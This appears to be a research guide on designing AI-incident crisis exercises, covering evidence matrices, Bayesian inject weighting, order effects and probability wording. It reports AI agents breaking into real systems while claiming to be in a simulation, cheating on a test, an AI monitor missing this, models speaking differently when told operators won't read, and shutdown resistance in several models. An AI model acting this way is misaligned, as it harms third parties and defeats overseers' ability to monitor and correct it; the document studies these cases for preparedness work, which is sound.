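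Anthropic first judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which models don't behave as their developers want. The models had written in their reasoning that they were in a simulation, and their instructions gave them reason to think so. Even then, the company said that Mythos 5 had gone further than was ideal.

In an alignment assessment published after the end of August, Anthropic withdrew the more generous reading. The company said it should not have used the models' statements about their beliefs to make such strong claims about what they believed. It had since tested those statements in several ways.

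Researchers showed fresh copies of Mythos 5 the computer output from the incident, one piece at a time, and asked whether each piece came from a real or a simulated system. The copies judged 79% of the pieces likely to be real. During the incident, the original model had clearly said this about only 1%. The comparison is a little unfair because only the copies were asked directly, but the original did describe the output as part of the simulation 72% of the time.

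In another test, the researchers replayed parts of the incident with altered evidence. Stronger hints that the internet was real made Mythos 5 more likely to say that it might be. When it was about to commit to publishing the package, it said so in 88% of replays, up from about 11%. The stronger hints did not significantly change its actions. An explicit statement that it had reached a live system on the public internet did stop it from publishing the package by its original route, although in 22% of those replays it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

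These results don't fit an honest misunderstanding very well, because good evidence against a sincere belief should have changed the model's behaviour. They don't fit complete indifference to real harm either, because the flat statement worked. Anthropic settled on biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and recklessness, in which it keeps pursuing its task even when this could cause harm. It found no sign that the models had goals beyond the task, worked together or tried to hide what they had done.

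The balance differed for each model. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was real but assumed it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often in replays with clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The research model had stopped by itself, but it carried on in most replays, so its decision to stop may have been luck.

Anthropic was assessing its own products, and it has signed an agreement with METR for an independent investigation. The revised account is less flattering to the company than the original, which is some reassurance.

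### Four kinds of evidence, and a slower fifth

Investigators in these cases relied mainly on four kinds of records, which became available at different times.

| Evidence | When it became available | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Activity logs | Hugging Face was analysing them by 16 July and published its reconstruction on 27 July. | They show actions but not reasons, and they may contain gaps, decoys or forgeries. |
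| Recorded model reasoning | Anthropic reviewed its own from 23 July. Outside investigators first saw OpenAI's on about 30 July. | Models do not write down everything that influences them, and may talk themselves into a false account. |
| Test instructions | Anthropic described its instructions on 30 July. OpenAI had not published its exact prompt by 26 August. | They may be false or fail to say what is off limits, and agents may also follow requests from one another. |
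| Network settings | Anthropic found its open connection in the search that began on 23 July. OpenAI said on 28 July that its test had no direct internet access. | Staff may describe the settings they intended, not the ones in force. |

Investigators got the logs first and used them to answer the narrowest question, what the agents had done. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The full number may be higher, because the reconstruction includes only the actions Hugging Face could recover, partly from an outside computer that the agents had used. At first, the commercial AI models Hugging Face tried would not process the logs because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company switched to a model it could run itself.

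Investigators risk misjudging a model's intent if they treat its recorded reasoning as a confession. Anthropic tested an AI monitor that reads models' reasoning for signs of sabotage or extreme recklessness, and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's repeated statements that everything was simulated. Mythos 5 also acknowledged possible harm in 27% of its answers when researchers told it that its operators would not read them, compared with 13% otherwise. The difference is modest, but it suggests that a model's answers depend partly on who it has been told will read them.

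Instructions and network settings are most useful for finding the cause when considered together. Anthropic's models had read that there was no internet, but the connection was open, so they could reach real systems without realising it. OpenAI's agents had no open connection and had to break through a barrier, which makes an innocent mistake much harder to believe. But neither record can show what a model would have done if it had known the truth. Anthropic and its partner believed for months that their tests had no internet access, so an official who asked them in June would have got a sincere but wrong answer.

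Replaying an incident with one thing changed can help answer questions the records leave open, but it takes longer. Anthropic's replays appeared more than a month after its first account. Replays are also imperfect because the simulation may not reproduce the original conditions and may start after the model has begun to misbehave. At OpenAI, outside investigators could not run replays of the main model at all. An exercise designer writing injects from this evidence would have good reason to deliver the logs within hours or days and the replay results only after the players have had to act.

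### When unclear instructions look like self-preservation

A model's resistance to being switched off may come from unclear instructions, even though it seems to be stronger evidence of intent than cheating on a test. Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, had reported such resistance in a setting where a shutdown would interrupt a model's work on a simple task. Google DeepMind's 2025 study *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* re-examined that setting with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The researchers concluded from the model's reasoning that it was misguidedly trying to finish what it took to be its main goal. The resistance disappeared when they stated explicitly that allowing the shutdown took priority.

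In the online discussion of *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, one reader argued that ambiguity was not the best explanation. A model might prefer to stay on because that is useful for many goals, but not strongly enough to disobey an explicit order. The response was that the case gave little evidence of a general drive to survive, as opposed to a narrower drive to finish the task. The experiment cannot settle this disagreement, because a model confused by ambiguous instructions and a model with a weak preference for staying on would both obey a clear order.

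Later results suggest that the answer varies between models. Palisade's *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs* reports more than 100,000 trials on 13 models. How often the models resisted shutdown depended on how strong and clear the instruction to allow it was, and on where that instruction appeared. Surprisingly, models were less likely to obey the instruction in the system prompt, which normally holds an operator's standing instructions, than in the user's message. Live Science's *AI models refuse to shut themselves down when prompted* reported that stricter wording mostly reduced resistance but did not end it, and that Grok 4's resistance rose from 93% to 97%.

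Unclear instructions therefore seem to explain Gemini's behaviour in that setting reasonably well, but not Grok 4's. If a scenario includes an agent that "refused to shut down", the designers should write down the exact instruction it received, because players would be right to ask for it.

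## How is the evidence written and released in stages?

In the Hugging Face case, investigators had the logs within days, but a reliable account of the motive took weeks. A designer who wants players to experience a similar delay has to decide how to settle the true cause of the fictional incident, how strongly each inject should point towards it, and when to release each inject.

### Four ways to settle the ground truth

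In RAND's Robot Insurgency, Smith and colleagues fixed the truth in advance and told players partway through that AI agents had attacked them. A fixed truth is easy to keep consistent because the control team can check every answer against one written account. It is also reasonably fair, since the facilitator can take players back through the evidence afterwards. However, people tend to judge reasoning by how things turned out, so a player who blamed rogue agents on a hunch will look wiser in the debriefing than one who weighed the evidence carefully and suspected China. Organisers can easily compare groups that had the same injects and truth, unless someone in an earlier group tells a later one the answer.

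Designers can also decide the true cause in advance and never reveal it. This keeps the control team's answers just as consistent, lets organisers reuse the scenario for longer, and prevents players from getting credit for a lucky guess. But players who have spent three hours on the scenario will want the answer, and without it they can't tell whether the scenario was carefully built or just vague. A reasonable compromise is to keep the cause secret but show players which explanations each inject supported, and how strongly.

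The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* forecast of very rapid AI development, rolls dice to set the AI's starting values in its exercises. In one exercise, about a dozen people acted out the next few years in 30-minute rounds, with Adler, an AI researcher, playing the AI. Adler's opening rolls produced an AI that was not evil but would put its own survival ahead of what was right for humanity. Other rolls can produce an AI that shares human values.

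A random draw stops players from working out the cause by guessing what the organiser intended. It can take more preparation, because an exercise that relies on written injects needs material that fits every possible result. In the AI Futures exercise, a player who knows the AI's values acts on them, so the evidence depends on how well that person plays the part. A random draw also makes runs harder to compare, because an organiser with three possible causes and twelve runs can expect only about four runs of each.

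The last option is to leave the truth open until play settles it, as some hobby games do. In Brindlewood Bay, a role-playing game about amateur detectives, nobody knows who the murderer is when play begins. According to The Alexandrian, a website about role-playing games, the players collect clues, agree on a theory and roll two dice. They add the number of clues they have found and subtract the mystery's complexity rating. A total of seven or more makes their theory true, with a complication if the total is below ten. If the number of clues equals the complexity rating, the theory has a 58% chance of being true, and two more clues raise this to 83%, whichever suspect the group names.

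Some players dislike this rule. *Thoughts on Brindlewood Bay* describes a group that felt it could have picked a suspect at random. *First Impressions* (2025) objects that players can blame the shady butler they suspected from the start. The objection is more serious for a crisis exercise, because structured ambiguity is supposed to make players question their first suspicion, and the rule lets them be right by agreeing on it.

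Matrix games, which professional wargamers also use, settle facts in a related way. Players argue for what should happen next, and successful arguments become part of the story. *Proposed Argument Format for Engle Matrix Games* describes the game world as a combination of the umpire's opening briefings, what players already know and earlier successful arguments. The umpire has to keep these consistent during play.

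In *Thumb on the scale*, Epstein (2026) measured how much an adjudicator's rulings can vary in a matrix-style exercise about the aftermath of the Hugging Face intrusion. A player states an action's chance of success, an adjudicator turns that into a target number, and a roll of a 20-sided die decides whether the action succeeds. Epstein took 378 actions from nine scripted games, kept the die rolls fixed and had AI adjudicators make the rulings again. When the same adjudicator ruled a second time, 3–6% of outcomes changed if it started from the rulebook's number, and 14–16% changed if it chose the number freely. Different adjudicators produced similar totals of successful actions, so an organiser who checked only the totals would have missed most of the changes.

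These changes affected one of the exercise's main findings, that a new generation of agents resumed the earlier agents' work. This happened in six of nine games under the original rules, but in all nine when a panel of four AI judges made the rulings. The finding depended on only 15 rulings. Epstein did not test human umpires, who may be more or less consistent than AI models. But if the truth is decided during play, two groups may reach different endings because of the umpire rather than their own actions.

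| Ground truth | Consistency | Fairness | Comparison between runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed and revealed later | High | Players can check their reasoning, though hindsight distorts the check | Easy until the answer leaks |
| Fixed and never revealed | High | Nobody gains from a lucky guess, but players cannot check the designers' work | Easy, and the secret lasts longer |
| Drawn by chance | High if the material fits every result | Players cannot guess the organiser's preference | Needs more runs |
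| Settled by play | Depends on the umpire | Agreement may count for more than evidence | Difficult |

If players are meant to practise diagnosis, designers should fix the true cause of the crisis before play, either by choosing it or by drawing it at random. They can leave the cause open for other purposes, such as finding out which causes a group of officials would think of without prompting.

### Choosing the explanations

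The evidence matrix is a table that designers fill in before the exercise and keep from the players until the debriefing. It has a column for each explanation and a row for each inject. Each cell gives the probability that players would receive that inject if that explanation were true. Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, described a similar grid in *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) to help intelligence analysts work out what happened. Exercise designers use the matrix to control how much players can infer.

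Designers should choose the columns first. If they list explanations as they come to mind, they may end up with five that involve different kinds of hacker and only one that involves a malfunction. Mengesha and colleagues note that 12 of 15 US national planning scenarios concerned terrorism, which skewed the list of capabilities that emergency planners drew from them. They instead choose a few yes-or-no questions in advance and find a scenario for every combination of answers.

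Two questions distinguish most causes of an AI incident: did a person intend the harm, and was the agent pursuing an aim its operators did not want? If only a person intended harm, an attacker was steering the agent. If only the agent had an unwanted aim, it acted by itself. If neither is true, something like a wrong setting misled the agent. If both are true, an attacker may have set off an agent that then went further than the attacker wanted. The example below omits this mixed case to keep the arithmetic short, but a real control team should have an answer ready because a player may well suggest it.

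### A worked example

Suppose an AI agent at a software company has broken into a hospital group's servers. The designers consider three explanations:

- **A:** an outside attacker is steering the agent.
- **B:** the agent is pursuing an aim its operators did not want.
- **C:** a wrong setting has misled the agent into treating the hospital as a practice target.

Bayes' rule is the standard method for updating probabilities when new evidence arrives. It multiplies each explanation's probability before the inject by the probability of seeing that inject if the explanation is true, then scales the three results to add up to 100%. An explanation's probability rises or falls depending on whether it made the inject more or less likely than the others did.

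The numbers in this table are invented, and each explanation starts at one third.

| Inject | If A | If B | If C | Updated A / B / C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent acted at machine speed | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 33% / 33% / 33% |
| 2. The agent used login credentials that someone had published online | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 50% / 33% / 17% |
| 3. The agent's recorded reasoning mentions a test | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 20% / 40% / 40% |
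| 4. Investigators find that the logs have been deleted | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.15 | 29% / 57% / 14% |

The numbers in a row do not need to add up to 1, because each is a probability within a different possible world.

Inject 1 doesn't help players tell the three explanations apart, because an AI agent works quickly whether an attacker, an unwanted aim or a wrong setting caused its actions. The inject can still be useful, because players may read too much into it and the facilitator can ask them why.

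Inject 2 makes the attacker the most likely explanation. Criminals collect published passwords, an agent looking for a way in might search for them, and a misled agent would more often use the access it already has. Multiplying one third by 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2 for these explanations, in that order, gives 0.200, 0.133 and 0.067. Dividing each by their total, 0.4, gives 50%, 33% and 17%.

Inject 3 makes the attacker less likely, because an attacker has little reason to mention a test in the agent's instructions. An agent that believes it is taking part in a test will probably write about it. The 0.3 under B allows for agents like OpenAI's, which were trying to cheat on a real test when they attacked Hugging Face. Inject 4 then makes the wrong setting less likely, because an agent that believes it is following instructions has no obvious reason to hide its work. The 0.15 allows for a routine clean-up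 that happened to delete the logs.

Players who reasoned perfectly from these numbers would suspect an attacker after inject 2, drop that view after inject 3 and end up leaning towards B without being sure. Designers can check the final result by multiplying the numbers in each column, which gives 0.0288, 0.0576 and 0.0144, a ratio of 2 to 4 to 1.

This method works only if each cell accounts for earlier injects. Suppose a second security firm reports that the logs are gone. The players already know this, so the report is about equally likely under all three explanations and should barely change the result. Designers who entered 0.6, 0.6 and 0.15 again would count the same fact twice.

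The cell values will usually be educated guesses. It helps if two or three people with technical knowledge fill in the matrix separately and then compare their answers. Epstein describes a similar practice in wargaming, where participants estimate odds independently, reveal them together and use the median. If one person writes 0.1 and another 0.7 for the same cell, the inject probably means different things to them and needs rewriting. But close agreement does not prove the estimate is sound. When Epstein had four AI judges rule as a panel, their rulings differed from the rulebook about as often when the judges nearly agreed as when they disagreed widely.

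After filling in the matrix, the designers still have to decide which explanation is true. They could choose C even though it ends at 14%, but if they choose an unlikely explanation every time, regular players will learn to bet against the evidence. Always choosing the most likely one would teach players to back it. The designers can avoid both problems by drawing one of seven slips of paper from a hat before play starts, with two marked A, four marked B and one marked C. Over many exercises run this way, an explanation that finishes at 57% would be true about 57% of the time. All three explanations are consistent with the same four injects, so only the control team's background notes and any later reveal need separate versions.

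### Finding the inject that gives the answer away

To find an inject that gives away the answer, designers should compare the values in its row. The ratio between the values matters more than how large they are.

Suppose the designers add a ransom demand in which a criminal group quotes the secret commands it sent to the agent. Such a demand may be unlikely even if an attacker is responsible (say 0.2), but it would be almost impossible under the other explanations (say 0.002). With a ratio of 100 to 1, the inject would raise the probability of A from 29% to about 98%, leaving players little to diagnose. A demand that quotes only details from the news would be much weaker evidence, because an opportunist could send one after any publicised break-in.

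A zero rules out an explanation permanently, because multiplying it by the numbers for later evidence still gives zero. If the designers want that explanation to remain possible, they should replace the zero with a small number or change the inject.

Several weaker clues can also reveal the answer when combined. An inject that favours A over B by 3 to 1 may look harmless, but three of them favour A by 27 to 1 if each adds new information. The designers should update the probabilities after every row and set a minimum for each explanation they want to keep credible. A minimum of 10% would work in the hospital example, where the lowest figure is 14%. This threshold is only a rule of thumb, and a short exercise for beginners may need clearer evidence.

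The opposite mistake is to write too many injects like the first one. Players then have plenty to read but no diagnostic evidence, and facilitators cannot show them in the debriefing what they should have noticed.

### Why the order matters to people

Swapping injects 2 and 3 does not change the final percentages. If players see the recorded reasoning first, C leads with 60%, and the published credentials then bring the three explanations to the same 20%, 40% and 40%. However, people often reach different conclusions when they see the same evidence in a different order.

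The psychologists Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn proposed an influential explanation in 1992, the belief-adjustment model. In this model, people adjust their current belief when new evidence arrives. The adjustment is larger when the belief has further to move, so supporting evidence has more effect on a weak belief and opposing evidence has more effect on a strong one.

In a simplified version, supporting evidence raises the belief by a fixed share of its distance from 100%, and opposing evidence lowers it by the same share of its current value. Suppose the share is one half, and a player who gives the attacker explanation a 50% chance then sees one supporting and one opposing item. If the supporting item comes first, the belief rises to 75% and then falls to 37.5%. If the opposing item comes first, it falls to 25% and then rises to 62.5%. In both cases the later item has more influence,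 which psychologists call a recency effect.

Hogarth and Einhorn's model predicts recency, meaning that the latest items count most, when people give a judgment after each item in a short, mixed series. If they hear a few simple items and answer only at the end, it predicts that the first items will count most. Complicated items produce recency even when people answer only at the end, because people tend to process them one at a time. Exercise injects are often complicated, and facilitators tend to ask for reactions as each one arrives, so designers should be careful about what players see just before an important decision.

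*Human-Centred Risk Mitigation for AI-Mediated Information Manipulation* (2026) proposes an exercise that begins with an ambiguous trigger and later adds apparent confirmation and pressure to react. At each stage, players list alternative explanations, state their confidence and say what evidence would change their assessment. Hogarth and Einhorn's model suggests that asking for a judgment at each stage could make the latest inject too influential. Asking players what would change their assessment might counteract this, but that is only a plausible guess.

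People can also fix on an early idea and miss better ones. In a 1964 experiment, the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter showed people pictures that slowly came into focus. Those who started with a blurrier image recognised the objects later. Bruner and Potter thought this was partly because wrong guesses were hard to reject. A very vague opening briefing might have a similar effect. Early fixation and recency can occur in the same exercise, because the first inject may determine which explanations players consider and the last which of those they prefer.

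Some players may assume hostile intent before they see much evidence. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), AI models played 21 simulated nuclear crisis games, and 18 had at least one accidental escalation. The models interpreted their opponents' accidents as deliberate aggression, which the study compares with a known error in real international crises. Designers can guard against players making the same assumption by including early evidence for an innocent cause. This may matter less for engineers, who may be more likely to suspect a fault first.

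These studies tested individuals or AI models, so they cannot show how strongly order affects a group of officials in a crisis exercise. An organiser with two groups could give one the published credentials first and the other the recorded reasoning first, then ask each group for probabilities after it has seen both injects. A difference between their estimates would be useful to discuss in the debriefing, but two groups are too few to show that the order caused it.

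### Releasing evidence by clock, action or request

*From Paper to Platform* (Švábenský, Vykopal and colleagues, 2024) describes a web-based system for running cybersecurity exercises. An instructor can release an inject by hand, or the system can send it after a set time or when a team reaches or misses a milestone. Organisers can write an exercise once and run it repeatedly under the same conditions.

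Releasing evidence at set times is best for comparing groups, because they all receive it on the same schedule. It also works well for outside events, such as a press report that would appear whatever the players did. But a group may still be discussing one clue when the next arrives.

Releasing evidence in response to players' actions feels more like an investigation, but groups quickly end up with different evidence. In the latest of Švábenský and colleagues' three runs, 12 student teams took part in an exercise that lasted 80 to 90 minutes. The first team visited the compromised website after about eight minutes, while the slowest took 30. If that visit had released the key clue, some teams would have had it for about a quarter of the exercise before others saw it. Five teams never dealt with the messages from affected employees, so they would have missed any clue that depended on them.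 An essential inject therefore needs a time limit after which players receive it anyway.

Releasing evidence when players request it shows what they think to ask. In *EduSOC* (2026), a classroom exercise, students investigate security alerts and can consult AI models that play a company's operational teams. The students have to judge for themselves how serious an incident is and whether to escalate it. A crisis exercise could let ministers question investigators in the same way, if the control team has prepared the answers.

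A negative answer is also evidence. Suppose a player asks after inject 2 whether anyone outside the company was sending the agent commands. The designers might decide that investigators would have a 70% chance of finding traces under A and a 5% chance under B or C. Finding traces would raise the probability of A from 50% to 93%, and finding none after a search would lower it to 24%. If the designers want to keep the question open, the investigators can say they have not finished searching, which should change the probabilities much less.

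A mix of methods seems most practical for a short exercise. Designers can release the main injects at set times, so that every group has the same basic evidence, and let players request further details. They can also give advisers different pieces of evidence, so that the advisers have real reasons to disagree.

### Retracted and corrected reports

Investigators sometimes have to withdraw earlier statements, as Anthropic did more than a month after its first account of its models' attacks. An exercise can include such a correction, but the control team needs to know how it affects the rest of the evidence.

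If investigators discover that nobody published the login credentials, the designers can remove inject 2 from the matrix and multiply the remaining rows again. This changes the result from 29%, 57% and 14% to 18%, 55% and 27%. If someone planted the false report, the forgery would be a separate inject with its own probabilities, because an attacker or a deceptive agent would have more reason to plant it than a misled agent would.

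Players may keep using information after they learn it is false. In a 1994 study, the psychologists Hollyn Johnson and Colleen Seifert gave people a series of messages about a warehouse fire. Early on, people read that a closet had contained paint and gas cylinders, and later that it had been empty. Many still relied on the paint and gas when answering questions about the fire. They did so less when they also received another explanation for the fire.

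A designer who wants players to abandon a false clue should therefore offer a better explanation along with the correction. To test whether players can abandon it without help, the designer can issue a retraction alone, which is harder for them. In both cases, players need to see what has changed. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* labels claims about that incident as confirmed, assessed, unknown or corrected. Injects could carry the same labels, with a date and source, so that players don't mistake a correction for a contradiction or a control team error.

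Players also need to know which doubts are part of the exercise. Švábenský and colleagues found that some teams refused to open certain exercise emails because they thought the emails might be malicious. The story began with a phishing attack, so their caution made sense, but it kept them from seeing messages they were supposed to read. The facilitator can prevent this by telling players at the start that all messages are safe to open, but that the fictional senders may be mistaken or lying.

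### Two exercises with a staged cause

The Institute for Security and Technology held its simulation on 8 April 2025, alongside a Johns Hopkins symposium in Washington. Participants first discussed the institute's research on AI risks, including malicious use and system failures, so they already had several explanations in mind when they received ambiguous intelligence about a possible loss of control at an AI laboratory. Later developments added signs of foreign interference, weaknesses in infrastructure and the possibility that China had developed artificial general intelligence.

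The later evidence therefore gave players more to explain. In an evidence matrix, this might mean adding a column for foreign interference partway through. Adding an explanation late is realistic, since the true cause of the Hugging Face intrusion was missing from the first public list of explanations. But it can confuse players who have to compare the new explanation with evidence they discussed an hour earlier, so the facilitator should let them review the earlier injects.

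Some participants in this simulation played China, which makes the ground truth harder to manage. A player representing a suspected government needs to know whether it was involved, or needs instructions to play someone who does not know. Otherwise, a confident denial may accidentally rule out one of the explanations. The institute's published account does not name a true cause, so the simulation is a precedent for releasing ambiguous evidence in stages but not for any particular way of deciding what actually happened. The organisers concluded that current crisis response models may not be equipped for the speed and ambiguity of AI threats, but they did not compare their players with a group that knew the cause.

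The pandemic exercise that the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Munich Security Conference held in March 2021 is a clearer example of a fixed cause that players learned later. Yassif, O'Prey and Isaac (2021), in *Strengthening Global Systems to Prevent and Respond to High-Consequence Biological Threats*, describe how 19 senior leaders and experts met online and followed the story through short fictional news videos. In the story, terrorists had released an engineered monkeypox virus on 15 May 2022, but the players did not know this at the start.

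| Stage and fictional date | Cases and deaths | What the scenario revealed about the cause |
|---|---|---|
| Move 1, 5 June 2022 | 1,421 cases, 4 deaths | Monkeypox had appeared in a country where it does not occur naturally, and the strain resisted existing vaccines. |
| Move 2, 10 January 2023 | 70 million cases, 1.3 million deaths | The strain had been engineered to resist vaccines. |
| Move 3, 10 May 2023 | 480 million cases, 27 million deaths | A terrorist group had made the virus with help from laboratory scientists and released it at train stations. |
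| Roundtable, 1 December 2023 | 3.2 billion cases, 271 million deaths | Players discussed how to pay for pandemic preparedness. |

Yassif and colleagues say they revealed the scenario step by step to reflect how little decision-makers would know about a real pandemic of unknown origin. The vaccine resistance in the first move is only partly diagnostic, because it makes deliberate engineering more plausible than it would be for an ordinary strain but does not distinguish an attack from a laboratory accident. The second move reveals that someone had engineered the virus, but either an attack or an accident could still explain its release.

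However, the exercise gave players little practice in deciding between those explanations. The first two moves focused on international warnings, national responses and medical supplies, and the revelation in the third led into a discussion of how to govern risky biological research. Players did discuss who should investigate an outbreak of unclear origin, and noticed a gap between the World Health Organization's medical role and the UN mechanism for investigating suspected deliberate attacks. But the set topics did not require them to name a culprit or choose a response that depended on who was responsible.

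Participants agreed that governments should act early on a no-regrets basis, using triggers set in advance. They wanted countries to slow the spread of disease and expand testing without waiting for certainty. Hiding the cause may have encouraged this view, but there are other likely reasons. The exercise took place a year into the COVID-19 pandemic, and its scenario contrasted a fictional country that acted early with one that played down the virus, took few or no measures against it and suffered far more.

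After the exercise, monkeypox spread internationally in 2022, at roughly the time the fictional outbreak was supposed to begin, and some people used the published scenario to spread disinformation. NTI had to explain that the timing was a coincidence and that it had no reason to think the real virus was engineered. Designers should clearly mark each realistic news video or intelligence report as exercise fiction, since it can circulate without the document that explains it.

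## How should a briefing state probability?

In March 1951, US intelligence agencies wrote that an attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped produce the estimate, recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that a few days later a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This jolted the official, whose staff had assumed much lower odds. Kent then asked the other board members who had agreed to the wording what odds they had in mind, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

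An exercise can easily go wrong in the same way. If players read in an inject that there is a "serious possibility" that an AI agent acted on its own, they may spend half an hour arguing about the response when they disagree about what the phrase means. Designers who use structured ambiguity want players to be unsure what caused the incident, but they still want the briefing's wording to be clear.

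Kent tied a few phrases to numbers. The first version had 11 phrases, but Kent dropped it because the evidence could not support such fine distinctions. The second had five: "almost certain" (93 ± 6%), "probable" (75 ± 12%), "chances about even" (50 ± 10%), "probably not" (30 ± 10%) and "almost certainly not" (7 ± 5%). Some colleagues, whom Kent nicknamed the poets, objected that this gave language a bogus precision, and Kent gave up on getting the agencies to agree on a fixed vocabulary.

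### The American and British scales

The United States and Britain both now have an official scale for stating probability. The American scale is in Intelligence Community Directive 203, *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI). Later amendments left the scale unchanged. The British scale, the Probability Yardstick, is in *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025), from the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), who sets standards for British analysts.

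| US term (ICD 203) | US range | UK term (PHIA) | UK range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance, remote | 1–5% | Remote chance | Above 0 to about 5% |
| Very unlikely, highly improbable | 5–20% | Highly unlikely | About 10–20% |
| Unlikely, improbable | 20–45% | Unlikely | About 25–35% |
| Roughly even chance, roughly even odds | 45–55% | Realistic possibility | About 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, probable | 55–80% | Likely, probable | About 55–75% |
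| Very likely, highly probable | 80–95% | Highly likely | About 80–90% |
| Almost certain, nearly certain | 95–99% | Almost certain | About 95% to just under 100% |

A 40% chance is "unlikely" on the American scale and a "realistic possibility" on the British one. The American ranges share endpoints, so 20% fits two terms, while the British ranges have gaps between them and no term for exactly 50%. A designer with players from both countries should choose one scale and use it in every inject.

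### Why confidence gets its own sentence

Analytic confidence describes how good the basis for a probability is. Most people would say that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and would be very sure of it. They might also say 50% for a bent coin they had never seen tossed, for lack of a better estimate. Ten heads in a row would hardly change the first estimate but would change the second a great deal.

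*Analytic Confidence and Political Decision Making* (Friedman and Zeckhauser, 2017) argues that decision-makers need to distinguish probability from confidence, and notes that analysts often struggle to define confidence. PHIA's confidence ratings (high, moderate or low) depend on the quality of the information, how rigorously analysts examined it, and how complex or fast-changing the situation is. A short statement with each rating explains where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how analysts could reduce it.

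Stating how confident analysts are in a probability, and why, helps players decide whether to wait. Suppose analysts put the chance that an agent acted on its own at 57%, with low confidence because they have read only half of its records. If they will finish the rest by evening, a minister may reasonably postpone an accusation until then. If they have already read everything and still say 57%, waiting for them probably won't help.

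ODNI does not allow analysts to put a confidence level and a probability in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. A 2019 paper by the National Intelligence University (2024) for US analysts reports that senior officials had been asking what sentences combining the two meant, and explains that the two measures are not fully independent. Analysts can sensibly say with moderate confidence that one country will "probably" invade another, but not with low confidence that it "almost certainly" will, because they shouldn't be nearly sure of something based on evidence they distrust.

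The paper also found that agencies disagreed about the criteria for each level and seemed to choose "moderate" by default. Players therefore learn very little from "moderate confidence" alone, so an inject should always include the reason for the rating.

### What readers think the words mean

A CIA survey found that analysts and policy officials agreed fairly well on what some probability words mean. About 80% of each group put "unlikely" within ten points of 20%. But for "serious possibility", the most common answer was 60% among analysts and 70% among policy officials, and only about half of each group came within ten points of their own group's most common answer.

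Printing the intended range might solve this, but where it appears matters. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) showed 924 members of the public eight sentences from US intelligence reports and asked what range of probabilities the authors meant. They randomly assigned people to see the probability words alone, with a link to the official table, with a pop-up showing the range, or with the range in brackets beside them.

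They then measured how far each reader's range overlapped with the official range. For example, a reader might think "very unlikely" means 1–15%, when the official range is 5–20%. Together the two ranges cover 19 percentage points and share 10 of them, an overlap of 53%.

| Where the official range appeared | Average overlap | Best estimates inside the official range |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 32% | 59% |
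| In a linked table | 39% | 64% |
| In a pop-up | 40% | 65% |
| In brackets beside the word | 66% | 82% |

Fewer than half of the people with a link to the table opened it, so a glossary at the back of the players' handbook will probably do little good.

The brackets group had the right answer in front of them, so the experiment shows that people noticed and accepted the definition, but not that it improved their decisions. The participants were volunteers reading alone at a computer, and more than half were in Australia. Officials who use the scale every week may need less help.

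The study followed earlier experiments by David Budescu and colleagues, who used sentences from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). Wintle and colleagues report that in one of those experiments, readers' best estimates fell within the official range 21% of the time with no guide, 19% with a table and 30% with brackets. The lower scores may partly reflect the overlapping ranges in the IPCC's scale, where "likely" means anything above 66% and so includes everything that is "very likely". In *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis* (2017), Ho, Budescu and colleagues built scales from the way people already use the words, and readers understood these better than the official ones. An exercise designer should still normally use the scale that players see at work, because they will have to read it in a real crisis.

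Wintle and colleagues' readers disagreed more about the meaning of "unlikely" than of "likely", with standard deviations of 21 and 13 points respectively. *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* describes an experiment that varied the order of the word and the number. People who read "unlikely (20% chance)" tended to think of outcomes at the far end of the possible range or beyond it, as if the word meant "almost never". When people read "20% chance (unlikely)", their answers fell fairly evenly on both sides of the correct one. It therefore seems better to put the number first.

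### What numbers do to officials' decisions

A common objection to numbers is that they make guesswork look scientific, and so encourage officials to act on it. Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser (2017), in *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision*, tested this on 407 national security officials, most of them military officers. The officials read about a proposed operation, with the risks stated in either words or numbers, and rated their support for it on a seven-point scale. In one version of a hostage rescue scenario, the hostages were "likely" to be at a certain compound, and special forces were "very likely" to get them out alive if they were there. In numbers, these chances were 65% and 80%.

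The numbers made officials more cautious. Among the 199 who read only this scenario, average support for the raid was 5.3 with words and 4.5 with numbers, while support for waiting for more information rose from 3.1 to 4.1. The effect was weaker among the other 208 officials, who also considered a drone strike and aid to local forces. Their overall support for action hardly differed between words and numbers, and the only significant drop was again in this version of the rescue. The evidence about officials therefore comes mostly from one scenario. A much larger sample of the public was more cautious overall when given numbers.

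There are at least two plausible explanations. Officials who saw the numbers could multiply 65% by 80% and see that the raid had only a 52% chance of saving the hostages, which is hard to work out from "likely" and "very likely". The numbers may also have implied a higher risk than the words did. Harm to civilians was "unlikely" in one version and had a 35% chance in the other, but the most common reading of "unlikely" in the CIA survey was 20%. If that is the reason, officials were responding to a higher risk, and numbers alone may not make people cautious.

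In a second experiment, the group of 208 made their own estimates of the chances that various statements about world affairs were true, again in words or numbers. Those who used numbers had average error scores 14% worse, because they chose figures too close to 0% or 100%. The difference came mainly from the weakest estimators. Among the better half, there was no significant difference between those who used words and those who used numbers.

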